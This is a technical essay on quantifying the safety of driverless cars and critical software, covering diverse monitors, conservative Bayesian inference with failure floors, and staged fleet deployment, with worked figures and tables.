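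The hardware term is large because the bound allows for the worst case, in which the simple channel's hardware fails only on demands that also defeat the complex channel. If engineers can justify treating these hardware failures as independent of the complex channel's failures, they can multiply h by p_A, which reduces the term to 10⁻¹⁰. If 1% of the hardware failures come from a cause that disables both channels, such as the loss of a shared power supply, that cause contributes 10⁻⁸. The pair's minimum failure probability therefore depends mostly on how well engineers have separated the hardware, and proofs about the program cannot reduce it.

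### Doubts that affect both channels

In practice nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, the assessor may begin to wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, which would count against the simple channel as well. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a further term, C, the probability that some shared mistake makes both channels fail:

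P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

Here p_A and p_B are the assessor's average estimates, assuming no shared mistake. With C at 10⁻⁵, p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels so that p_A and p_B are 10⁻⁴ reduces their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays just above 10⁻⁵.

They chose 10⁻⁵ for C partly because British nuclear guidance recommends it as the claim limit for common-cause faults, which is the lowest value that a safety case may claim. Zhao and colleagues mention a claim of 10⁻⁹ per demand for the combined safety systems of the British version of the European Pressurised Reactor. That claim can be true only if shared causes make the combined systems fail on no more than one demand in a billion.

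An assessor can avoid choosing C by stating a confidence in each channel separately, then multiplying the claimed bounds and adding the doubts. Someone who is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% sure that the product is below 10⁻⁸, however the two beliefs are linked.

The remaining doubt can dominate the expected failure rate. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an assessor is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% sure that p_B is below 10⁻², with h at 10⁻⁷. The expected probability of system failure could still be as high as 5%, because nothing limits how bad the channels are if the assessor is wrong. Outer limits are easy to overlook, but if the assessor is also certain that p_A is no worse than 10⁻³ and p_B no worse than 10⁻¹, the figure falls by a factor of about 10,000, to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶.

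AI systems that write machine-checked proofs could lower p_B with little effort. A small program can check such a proof, so relying on it need not require trusting the AI. Littlewood and Rushby considered values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for software with strong evidence of this kind. If proofs took less work to produce, many more components could have that evidence, but this would not change h.

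They would not lower C either, since a program can provably meet a specification that is wrong. The coding agents' shared failures suggest that C might even rise if developers used one AI model to write the specification and the software for both channels.

### Guarding a learned driver

A reactor can shut down and wait, but a car has to keep driving until it can stop safely. For systems that work continuously, Littlewood and Rushby consider a complex channel that does all the work and a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the complex channel does something unsafe. Another part of the system must then take over. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most

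M + F × p_B

where F is how often the complex channel behaves dangerously, p_B is the probability that the monitor is not fault-free, and M is the rate of failures from anything the two share, such as a sensor.

Suppose a learned driver does something dangerous once in 100,000 hours and the monitor has a 99.9% chance of being fault-free. Multiplying the rate of dangerous actions by the 0.1% chance of a faulty monitor gives 10⁻⁸ per hour. If 1% of the dangerous actions come from a sensor fault that also prevents the monitor from detecting them, M is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and even a perfect monitor could not bring the total below that. The formula also assumes that the car can stop safely after an alarm.

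A monitor's effectiveness depends on what it checks. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer that controlled fuel transfer gave correct commands but could not send them. A separate device measured the low fuel level, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that device unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

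A monitor can also do harm by acting when it should not. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The monitor was working as specified, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast because it had stalled, and the pilots' screens went blank while they were trying to recover. The equivalent in a car would be braking suddenly in fast traffic for an obstacle that isn't there.

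### Guards that need perception of their own

Some learned systems are easy to guard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back.

A driverless car is much harder to guard, because whether an action is safe depends on what is around the car. A conventional program can easily check that a planned path avoids every object on a list. But if learned perception produced the list and left out a pedestrian, the program will approve a path through that person. The monitor's software may be free of faults, but the missing pedestrian belongs in M, where p_B has no effect.

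A single fault can still cause a car with several sensors to fail if one program combines their results. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to other to bicycle to unknown, and never correctly predicted her path.

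Bloomfield and Rushby propose several layers of protection for a self-driving car, much as a nuclear plant has a control system, a limiting system and an emergency shutdown. The main driving system uses machine learning for perception. A second system, also learned but built differently, only has to detect objects and keep the car well away from them, without having to tell a cyclist from a pushchair. The last layer is a conventional emergency brake that uses no machine learning. The learned layers should make emergencies rare enough that the brake's abrupt stops are tolerable, but the strong safety claim depends only on the brake.

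The weakness of this plan is that the guard may not cover every dangerous action. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US classification of crashes with 37 categories, and tests in which existing automatic brakes did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. If a conventional guard can deal with 90% of a learned driver's dangerous actions, the other 10% remain, however certain anyone is that the guard is fault-free. A driver that takes 10⁻⁵ dangerous actions per hour would then still take 10⁻⁶ per hour that the guard can't deal with. This uncovered share limits the benefit of a guard, as β does for a second channel.

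To improve coverage, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several conventional guards, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD. An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a motorway guard would look further ahead and reduce speed. Another component would have to recognise the current conditions and select the right guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is simple enough to do without AI, or with AI that people can reasonably trust, but if the component chose wrongly, the car could meet a danger that its guard does not cover.

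Sometimes it is easier to change the task. A shuttle bus that shares its route with pedestrians needs learned perception, and so does any guard meant to protect them fully. If the bus ran on a separate, fenced track, a conventional guard that checks its position and speed could be enough.

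## How the failure floor enters the Bayesian calculation

A simple guard gives an assessor some confidence in a driverless car before it has driven a mile on public roads, and test miles without a death add more. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines the two, and takes the failure floor, p_l, as one of its inputs. The floor doesn't affect the result if nobody dies in the test, but after a single death it can change the length of the required test by billions of miles.

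### Why a complete prior can mislead

A complete prior distribution gives a probability to every possible range of failure rates, but nobody has evidence that detailed about a new car. As a shortcut, assessors often choose a convenient curve that agrees with the little they know.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car causes at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the human rate in 2013. The assessor represents this belief with an exponential curve, which is highest at zero and falls smoothly. Only one exponential curve puts 90% of the probability below that rate, and it leaves a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that the car is worse than human drivers. A death on the first mile would raise this only to about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁸. The assessor never claimed this much certainty, which comes entirely from the shape of the curve at high rates, where there was no evidence.

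When a test produces many failures, the data soon outweigh the choice of prior distribution, but *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures the conclusions are "seriously sensitive" to whatever the prior adds. Tests of systems that are meant to fail once in a billion hours always produce few or no failures.

### Two beliefs and a search for the worst case

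Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for only two statements about the unknown failure rate X:

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ

Pr(X ≥ p_l) = 1

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) starts from two statements about the prior, one giving the assessor's confidence in the engineering goal and the other expressing certainty about the failure floor. Infinitely many prior distributions satisfy both. For each of them, Bayes' theorem gives a confidence in the claimed bound p after the test, and CBI reports the lowest, so nobody can object that the assessor picked a favourable prior.

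Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes this search easy, because the worst case always consists of just two failure rates. Suppose the test covers n miles with k deaths, and the claimed bound p is higher than ε. If the true rate is x, the probability of that record is proportional to

L(x) = xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

which statisticians call the likelihood. The proof has three steps:

1. Divide the possible rates into those from p_l to ε, those between ε and p, and those above p. Within each range, some single rate has a likelihood equal to the prior's average over the range. Moving all the range's probability to that rate leaves the result unchanged, so three points can stand in for any prior.
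2. A rate between ε and p satisfies the claim, so any probability there raises the confidence. The two beliefs do not require any probability there, so the worst case has none.
3. Two points remain. The confidence is lowest when the probability θ sits at whichever rate between p_l and ε makes the record least likely, and the other 1 − θ sits at whichever rate above p makes it most likely.

If x₁ and x₃ are these two rates, the confidence is

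c = θL(x₁) / [θL(x₁) + (1 − θ)L(x₃)]

The two points are like two possible cars, one good and one bad, and the assessor does not know which is on the road. The theorem gives the pair for which the test record is the weakest evidence that the car is the good one.

### Testing without failures

The safer a car is, the more likely it is to complete a test without a death. The good car with the lowest chance of a clean record is therefore the least safe one that still meets the goal, with a rate of exactly ε. The bad car with the highest chance is the one just above p. Neither depends on the failure floor, so p_l drops out. For small rates, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence c is

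n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

The formula is easier to follow with odds. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the car is good gives odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by only 2.1. That takes 69 million miles if the claim is that the car is no worse than human drivers and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts at 10% has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues published the same two figures. Kalra and Paddock's classical figure of 275 million miles lies between them and corresponds to a prior confidence of about 49%.

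The shorter test depends on the 90% being right. If the evidence really justified only 70%, the car would need 194 million miles.

The advantage of a strong prior also disappears as the claim approaches the goal, as the table shows for an engineering goal 100 times safer than human drivers:

| Claimed safety, compared with human drivers | CBI, θ = 0.9 | CBI, θ = 0.1 | Classical test |
|---|---|---|---|
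| Equally safe | 69 million miles | 476 million | 275 million |
| 10 times safer | 760 million | 5.2 billion | 2.7 billion |
| 50 times safer | 6.9 billion | 47 billion | 13.7 billion |
| 90 times safer | 62 billion | 425 billion | 24.7 billion |
| 100 times safer | impossible | impossible | 27.5 billion |

When the claim is that a car is more than about 75 times safer, the classical test is shorter even for the assessor who starts at 90%. A car that just meets the goal and one that narrowly misses the claim have almost the same death rate, so telling them apart takes an enormous number of miles.

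### Bounds that no test can support

The last row of the table is impossible for CBI because the first belief does not specify how far below ε the rate might be. The whole 90% probability could be exactly at ε. That prior gives zero probability to any rate below ε, and no amount of safe driving can change that. On these beliefs alone, confidence in any bound stricter than ε is therefore zero.

More evidence about the design can remove this limit. If the assessor also had good grounds for 50% confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹¹ or lower, about 70 billion miles without a death would support a bound of 5 × 10⁻¹¹. But no further belief can support a bound below p_l, because the assessor is already certain that the rate is not that low. To support a lower bound, the developers would have to change the machine or the assessor would have to accept that the estimate of p_l was too high. The test cannot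 correct that estimate, for the same reason that it cannot support a bound below ε.

To show that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, its developers therefore need a stricter goal. If they are 90% confident that the car meets a goal of being 1,000 times safer, the test takes 7.6 billion miles. At Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, that would take about 37 years, compared with 135 years for the classical test. This is much shorter, but still far too long to complete before deployment.

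CBI is much more practical for modest targets. Zhao and colleagues suggest that vehicles in restricted industrial or agricultural areas might need only a goal of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile and a bound of 10⁻³. With 90% prior confidence, about 830 failure-free miles are enough, compared with 3,000 for the classical test.

### What one death changes

Because a safer car is less likely to cause a death, the good car that makes a record containing a death least likely is usually the safest one the assessor's beliefs allow, with a rate of p_l. At Zhao and colleagues' illustrative floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, that car would have about one chance in 14 million of causing a death in 69 million miles, while a car slightly worse than human drivers would quite probably cause one. If 69 million miles without a death had brought the assessor to 95% confidence, a death on the next mile would reduce that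 confidence to less than two in a million.

With the good car at p_l and the bad one at p, the odds after a test with k deaths are

c / (1 − c) ≈ [θ / (1 − θ)] × (p_l / p)ᵏ × eⁿᵖ

Every death multiplies the odds by the tiny ratio p_l/p, and the miles have to make up for it. Solving for n gives

n ≈ (1/p) × {ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] + k ln(p / p_l)}

This is a simplification, derived from Theorem 1 for small rates. Zhao and colleagues print a longer, exact formula. The short one holds if p_l is far below p, if the observed death rate k/n is no higher than p, and if

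n / k < ln(ε / p_l) / (ε − p_l)

With their numbers, the right-hand side is about 106 billion miles per death. If a car has driven more miles per death than that, its record is good enough to be less likely from a car at ε than from a car at p_l. The worst case then places the good car at ε again, so the floor again has no effect on the result.

The formula reproduces both examples published by Zhao and colleagues, who compare CBI with two standard priors, the uniform and the Jeffreys. The Jeffreys prior is a common default that gives more weight to rates near zero.

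| Miles needed for 95% confidence | One death, bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 43 deaths, bound of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 0.95 billion | 6.33 billion |
| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| CBI with θ = 0.9, published | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |
| CBI with θ = 0.9, short formula | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

Zhao and colleagues also list classical figures of 243 million and 4.97 billion miles, which look much better but are for an easier test. They match the usual formula for the miles needed to show that a car beats the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ when its observed death rate equals the bound in the table. A classical test of the bound itself takes about as many miles as the uniform prior requires.

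In both examples, CBI requires more miles than either standard curve, even though it starts from 90% confidence in a demanding goal. This reverses the earlier result, in which the same prior confidence reduced the required test from 275 million miles to 69 million. For the claim that a car is as safe as human drivers, one death raises the CBI requirement from 69 million miles to 1.56 billion, while the classical requirement rises only to 435 million.

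The 10⁻¹⁵ floor should not be applied to the two deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, because it excludes crashes caused by other road users. If the claim covers only deaths caused by the car's own driving, and assuming there were none, an assessor who began with 90% confidence in the engineering goal could then be 99.4% confident that the rate of such deaths is below 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. An assessor who began with 10% confidence could be only 67% confident. Both figures assume that the car did not change across Waymo's software releases.

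Zhao and colleagues also consider a company that blames a death on bad luck and asks to keep testing. If the company had driven 69 million miles before the death, it would need about 1.5 billion more to restore its original claim. A company with a longer record would have a stricter claim to restore, and the extra distance rises to a peak of about 66 billion miles. It then falls and, for extremely long records, approaches 1/ε, or 9.2 billion miles. This limit does not depend on p_l, but it applies only after roughly 100 billion clean miles, so it is little help to any real company.

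### Why a lower floor makes recovery harder

After a death, the required mileage depends on the failure floor in a surprising way. For one death, 90% prior confidence and a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, the formula gives:

| Failure floor, deaths per mile | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 2.2 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.9 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 5.6 billion |
| 0 | no distance is enough |

A lower floor makes it harder to stay confident in the car after a death, even though it means that the technology can be safer. In the worst case, a lower floor means that the good car may be safer, which makes it harder to believe that this car has just killed someone. With a floor of zero, the whole 90% could belong to a car that never fails. A single death rules that car out and leaves only the bad one.

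Each thousandfold reduction in the floor adds the same 1.7 billion miles, because the formula depends on p_l only through its logarithm. Some uncertainty about the floor is therefore tolerable. The estimated fraction of silent hardware errors that kill someone could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but that would change the 3.9 billion miles by less than half.

The effect also gives developers a reason to overstate the floor. A company that has had a fatal accident could shorten its test by arguing that its technology can't be very safe. An assessor should demand evidence for a high floor, since a low one is always the cautious choice. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, advise assessors who are unwilling to rule out very low rates to lower the floor, to zero if necessary, and then check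 how much the conclusion depends on it. Lowering the floor doesn't reduce confidence when there have been no failures, but after one failure, a floor of zero leaves no confidence at all.

### A separate floor for each kind of failure

A floor above zero may not be enough either. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that decides whether to let a driverless car make its planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening when it should not or by not intervening when it should. They assume 90% prior confidence that the probabilities of these two failures total at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision.

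If the assessor is certain only that the total failure rate is above some floor, and knows which kind of failure has occurred, then one failure destroys confidence permanently. In the worst case, the good monitor has only the other kind of failure. Its total failure rate is still above the floor, but it could not have produced the failure that the assessor saw.

Confidence can recover if each kind of failure has its own floor, but the recovery may be very slow. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for each kind, a monitor that fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions needs about ten trillion more to restore confidence. An assessor who ignored the difference between the two kinds of failure would ask for only about ten billion.

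The same problem arises when p_l comes from statistics on burst tyres. Those statistics show that even a very good car will occasionally kill someone because a tyre bursts, but not that it will occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian. If the first death in a test is a pedestrian whom the car did not detect, a floor based on burst tyres cannot prevent the collapse in confidence. The assessor needs a separate floor for errors of perception.

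Salako and Muhammad suggest taking such a floor from estimates of the Bayes error or from benchmarks on which the best pedestrian detectors still make mistakes. Benchmarks are weak evidence for a floor because they show only how well detectors have done so far. The Bayes error is the right quantity, but existing estimates of it can be too high, as Ushio and colleagues' study of animal images showed.

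Leaving out the kinds of failure can make a supposedly conservative result too optimistic, because CBI guarantees the lowest confidence only for the evidence and statistical model that the assessor puts into it. If the records give only the number of failures, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest result. For two failures of a monitor, the possible combinations are two wrong interventions, two missed interventions, or one of each.

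### Sound caution or an artefact

It is hard to accept that one death should reduce confidence from 95% to almost nothing. The drop depends on a worst-case prior that no sensible assessor would hold, in which a car either kills someone once in 10¹⁵ miles or is slightly worse than human drivers, with nothing in between. This prior also changes with the test result. The good car's rate is ε before the death and 100,000 times lower afterwards, and nobody could believe both at once.

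Salako and Muhammad reply that nobody is supposed to hold the worst-case beliefs. The worst-case belief is consistent with both stated beliefs, and an assessor who held it before the test would have been right to doubt the car. In an earlier paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), they call the complaint that a result of zero is too conservative "misguided". In their view, such a result shows that the assessor's evidence is too weak to rule out a very unfavourable conclusion.

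They are right about the logic, but the result is easy to misread. Calculating the highest confidence that the two beliefs allow, as well as the lowest, makes it clearer. Statisticians do this in robust Bayesian analysis, the wider field to which CBI belongs. After 69 million miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is between 95% and 100%, depending on the prior. If a death follows, the range is from less than 0.0002% to 100%. The top of the range stays at 100% because the remaining 10% of the probability could all lie between the goal and the claimed bound. The low figure therefore means that the two beliefs and the test record no longer settle whether the car is at least as safe as human drivers, not that it is almost certainly worse.

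Whether the collapse is reasonable depends on where the prior confidence came from. An assessor who bases θ on the record of similar, carefully verified systems believes something close to the worst case, namely that the car is probably free of design faults and, if so, can kill someone only through a rare hardware failure. If the car then kills someone through a software error, the assessor no longer has that reason to trust it and should lose a great deal of confidence.

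The collapse is harder to defend if the confidence came from a different source, such as billions of simulated miles. The simulations might suggest that the car has a few rare faults and causes about one death in 20 billion miles. One real death would then be unlucky, but it would not refute the assessor's reasons for trusting the car.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, offer guidance for when the worst-case prior looks absurd. The assessor may have left out a belief that the evidence supports, or made a mistake in expressing the evidence mathematically. The prior may also be an extreme version of quite plausible ones, in which case unwelcome consequences alone are not grounds for dismissing it.

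For the driverless car, the most likely explanation is often a missing belief. Suppose the assessor can split the 90% into 60% for a rate between 10⁻¹¹ and the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 30% for a rate below 10⁻¹¹. By the same reasoning as in Theorem 1, the worst case now puts the 60% at a rate of exactly 10⁻¹¹, and the other 30% contributes almost nothing after a death. For a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, the required distance falls from 3.9 billion miles to about 1.7 billion, and it stays there even if p_l is zero.

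The extreme sensitivity to p_l is therefore partly an artefact of stating only two beliefs. An assessor can avoid it without being certain of any floor if there is good evidence that the rate is probably not extremely low. Such evidence should not be hard to find for a whole car. If failures of tyres, brakes and other parts lead to even 0.1% of road deaths, they alone account for about 10⁻¹¹ deaths per mile. Like the floor itself, though, this evidence helps only with the kind of deaths it concerns.

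The assessor should state the extra belief before the test begins, because after a fatal accident a company has a strong incentive to claim that it never expected its car to be that safe.

### Conservative for one claim only

Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper generalises the calculation to any number of stated beliefs. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into as many ranges as the evidence supports and gives a probability for each. The worst-case prior puts the whole probability of each range at a single point, usually one of its ends. If the lowest range starts at zero and failures have occurred, the assessor needs at least three ranges, because with only two the answer is always zero. The example of the divided 90% gave a non-zero answer because it had a third range.

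Unlike Theorem 1, their solution gives the probability that the software will handle its next m demands without a failure. With a uniform prior, 4,602 successful demands are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. Salako and Muhammad repeated the calculation using only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to failure rates below 10⁻⁶ per demand, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The requirement rose to 46,861 demands. With one failure, it was 52,320 demands, compared with 9,229 for the full uniform prior. As the assessor divides the uniform prior into more and narrower ranges, the CBI result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. The tenfold difference in the failure-free case therefore measures how much of the apparent confidence came from details of the prior that an assessor might have been unable to justify.

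The worst-case priors in this work differ from those in Theorem 1 because the claim is different. Salako and Muhammad say that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, given particular beliefs and data. Zhao and colleagues make the same point and warn that using the worst-case prior for one claim to assess another can only err towards optimism.

The error can be large. Suppose a car with 90% prior confidence has driven one million miles without a death, and a regulator wants to know its expected death rate, the average over all the rates it might have. The prior that gives the least confidence in the human-level bound puts a bad car's death rate just above that bound, where the car is hardest to distinguish from one that satisfies the claim. With this prior, the expected rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, well below the human rate.

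The expected rate also depends on how bad the bad car is. A car that kills someone once in a million miles has a 37% chance of surviving the test, and it would do far more harm in service. The prior that gives the highest expected rate sets the bad car's death rate close to that level, and the expected rate is then 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. This is 33 times the first answer and more than three times the human rate, even though the car, the two beliefs and the test record are the same.

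## Predicting future safety from past safe operation

A regulator deciding whether a fleet of self-driving vehicles may run for another year mainly wants to know whether it is likely to kill anyone in that year. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, argue that this is the real question and that estimating a failure rate is only one way to answer it. A forecast for a limited period is also easier to support than a claim that the failure rate is very low. For example, a fleet that will drive a million miles next year has a 99% chance of killing nobody even if it is no safer than human drivers.

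### Surviving any number of demands

Suppose a program is fault-free with probability P. If it is, it survives every demand. If it isn't, it fails each demand with some probability q and survives m independent demands with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. Overall,

Pr(no failure in m demands) = P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵐ ≥ P

The second term shrinks towards zero as m grows, but the first does not change. A program that is 90% likely to be fault-free therefore has at least a 90% chance of surviving any number of demands. Confidence in a bound on the failure rate gives no such guarantee. An assessor may be 95% sure that a program fails less than once in a thousand demands, but a program with a failure rate just below that bound would almost certainly fail within a million demands.

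*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this result to explain how aircraft certification could work. Under DO-178C, developers check requirements and code for faults but never measure a failure rate. If those checks justify 99% confidence that the software is fault-free, it has at least a 99% chance of running without failure for the life of the aircraft type, which could be a billion flights. The paper proposes this explanation as a hypothesis to test with certifiers, who would have to say how much confidence in fault-freeness the checks justify.

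Careful development does not guarantee a high P. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

### Adding physical failures

If hardware makes even a system with no design faults fail at the failure floor, p_l, on each demand, the guarantee becomes

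Pr(no failure in m demands) ≥ P(1 − p_l)ᵐ

This falls towards zero as m grows. With P at 0.9 and p_l at 10⁻⁹ per demand, it gives:

| Demands | Guarantee without physical failures | Guarantee with physical failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 10⁸ | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 10⁹ | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.90 | 0.00004 |

The published versions avoid this decline by leaving out physical failures. Rushby and colleagues consider only software. Bishop and colleagues count only accidents caused by the design of the self-driving function, excluding physical failures, fatally reckless driving by others and acts of God. The restriction is necessary because survival is independent of m only if a fault-free system has a failure probability of exactly zero. It is reasonable for deciding whether to trust the software, but a forecast for the whole vehicle must also include the chance that its hardware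 survives.

The formula with p_l is optimistic because p_l is the lowest failure rate the hardware could have. A forecast should instead use a rate that the hardware is unlikely to exceed. When an assessor recalculates confidence after a death, the cautious choice is a floor that is probably too low. Using the same value for both calculations would make one of them too optimistic.

Leaving out physical failures also requires investigators to decide which failures are physical. The JetBlue A320 incident, for example, may have required both a cosmic ray and a weakness in the software. Confidence in the software is unchanged if investigators count the incident as physical, but if they count it as a design failure, it proves that the software was not fault-free and reduces P to zero.

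For a complex car with learned components, P may be close to zero even before any accident. Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing P with the probability that the failure rate is below some small value, q_S. The predicted chance of surviving m demands can then never exceed (1 − q_S)ᵐ. If q_S is 10⁻³ per demand, the forecast for the next thousand demands is at most 37%, even after a billion demands without a failure. Physical failures impose a similar limit, but this one depends on the assessor's evidence, so more verification can lower q_S without any change to the car.

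### Staged deployment

Companies usually start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this "bootstrapping" confidence and calculate how fast the fleet can safely grow.

Suppose a fleet has met T demands without a failure and will meet another kT. Let s be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first T. By Bayes' theorem,

Pr(no failure in the next kT) = [P + (1 − P)sᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)s]

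The value of s is unknown, so the method uses the one that gives the lowest chance of no failure in the next stage, as in conservative Bayesian inference. This worst case lies between a very bad system, which would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one, which would probably survive the next stage too. For P = 0.9 and k = 5, the worst-case system fails on average once in 2.7T demands. Using that value of s, the chance of no failure in the next stage is 94%.

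The result depends on the ratio of future to past operation, not on either amount alone. Bishop and colleagues calculate the P needed for 95% confidence:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Future time, as a multiple of elapsed time, for a steadily growing fleet | P needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.05 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
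| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If P, the prior probability that the software is fault-free, is 0.92, a fleet of constant size that has run for two months without an accident can run for another ten months, compared with six if P is 0.9. Most of the confidence in these predictions comes from what the assessor believed before the fleet began operating. To predict safety over a period 100 times as long as the past record, an assessor must already be about 95% sure that the software is fault-free.

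The second column allows for a factory that adds vehicles at a constant rate. The number of vehicles then grows in proportion to time, t, and total operation in proportion to t². For total operation to reach k + 1 times its present amount, total time must reach √(k + 1) times its present length. The safe period ahead is therefore

(√(k + 1) − 1) × t

which is 1.45t when k is 5. After one year, the fleet can operate for about another 17 months.

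A sudden increase in production shortens the safe period. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. If the fleet stays that size, the safe period is another ten years. If production then starts at ten vehicles a month, the safe period drops to about ten months. Starting at three a month and moving to ten a year later keeps it above 15 months.

Bishop and colleagues also apply the method to a car that nobody expects to be fault-free. The developers are 80% confident that it has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and want a 90% chance of no accident during early tests. Under these conditions, they can plan three times as much driving as the cars have already done. One car drives for a month, three for the next month and nine for the month after. The cars have then driven for 13 car-months, so they can drive for another 39, or 4.3 months for nine cars.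 At 10,000 kilometres a month per car, a car that meets the accident limit has at most about a 1% chance of an accident in the first 100 car-months, so treating it as fault-free is reasonable for about that long.

In this model, a single accident removes all confidence in the car, so the method stops being useful once even an acceptable car is likely to have had one. A car that kills someone once in 100 million miles on average has a 10% chance of doing so in its first 10 million, and a 50% chance by 70 million. Bishop and colleagues consider losing all confidence reasonable after an accident very early in testing, but not after long service. Their method therefore suits the early tests of a robotaxi, or the whole life of a few self-driving trucks in a mine.

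### The risk to people on the road early

Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, objects to the whole approach. In the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman argues that bootstrapping from test miles exposes people on public roads to undue risk, and that arguments from "probably perfect" software and the phased release of updates do the same. In the slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), Koopman calls "safety testing" without a driver in the car unsafe. Later slides (Koopman, 2024) add that a safety argument should not allow risk to increase for any group, and that vulnerable groups deserve extra protection.

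The mathematics supports part of this objection. Before the first stage there is no past operation, so the only guarantee is P. If P is 0.9, the chance of a fatal accident in the first stage could be as high as 10%, however short the stage, because nothing limits how bad a faulty car might be. Human drivers have about a 0.1% chance of killing someone in 100,000 miles. A regulator who accepts a 5% chance over that distance accepts about 46 times the human risk.

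In the earlier example of a car with a million clean miles, the highest possible expected death rate was more than three times the human rate. This maximum falls roughly in inverse proportion to the clean distance, so it reaches the human rate after about 3.6 million miles. The people who shared the road with the car during those miles took any extra risk, and later road users get most of the resulting protection.

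Bishop and colleagues thank Koopman for comments on their work but do not reply directly to this objection. They argue for staged deployment because very low rates cannot be confirmed without extensive operation, and controlling the growth of the fleet keeps the risk at a level the decision maker considers acceptable. The total risk is also limited, since the chance that a design fault ever causes an accident is at most 1 − P, however many stages follow.

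This answers a complaint about the total risk, but not one about who bears it. A regulator could require the first stage to be no riskier than human driving. For a first stage of 100,000 miles, the company would then need a P of about 99.9% for the worst-case guarantee, or would have to keep trained safety drivers in the cars. Evidence for a P that high would have to come from design and verification. Koopman's proposal similarly bootstraps confidence in the safety case instead of relying on accumulated miles.

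### When driving conditions change

Every forecast so far assumes that future demands resemble past ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter, and point out that a single test car cannot sample every region where a fleet will operate.

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, gives each driving condition its own accident rate and its own share of the miles. The overall rate is the sum of each share multiplied by its rate. Test driving updates both. In an invented example, five cars drive 500 miles without an accident, many of them in the most dangerous condition:

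| Condition | Expected share of miles, before → after | Expected accidents per mile, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% → 22.8% | 0.0066 → 0.0047 |
| 2 | 10% → 22.2% | 0.0025 → 0.0022 |
| 3 | 40% → 24.8% | 0.0013 → 0.0012 |
| 4 | 30% → 17.7% | 0.0020 → 0.0019 |
| 5 | 10% → 12.5% | 0.0025 → 0.0022 |

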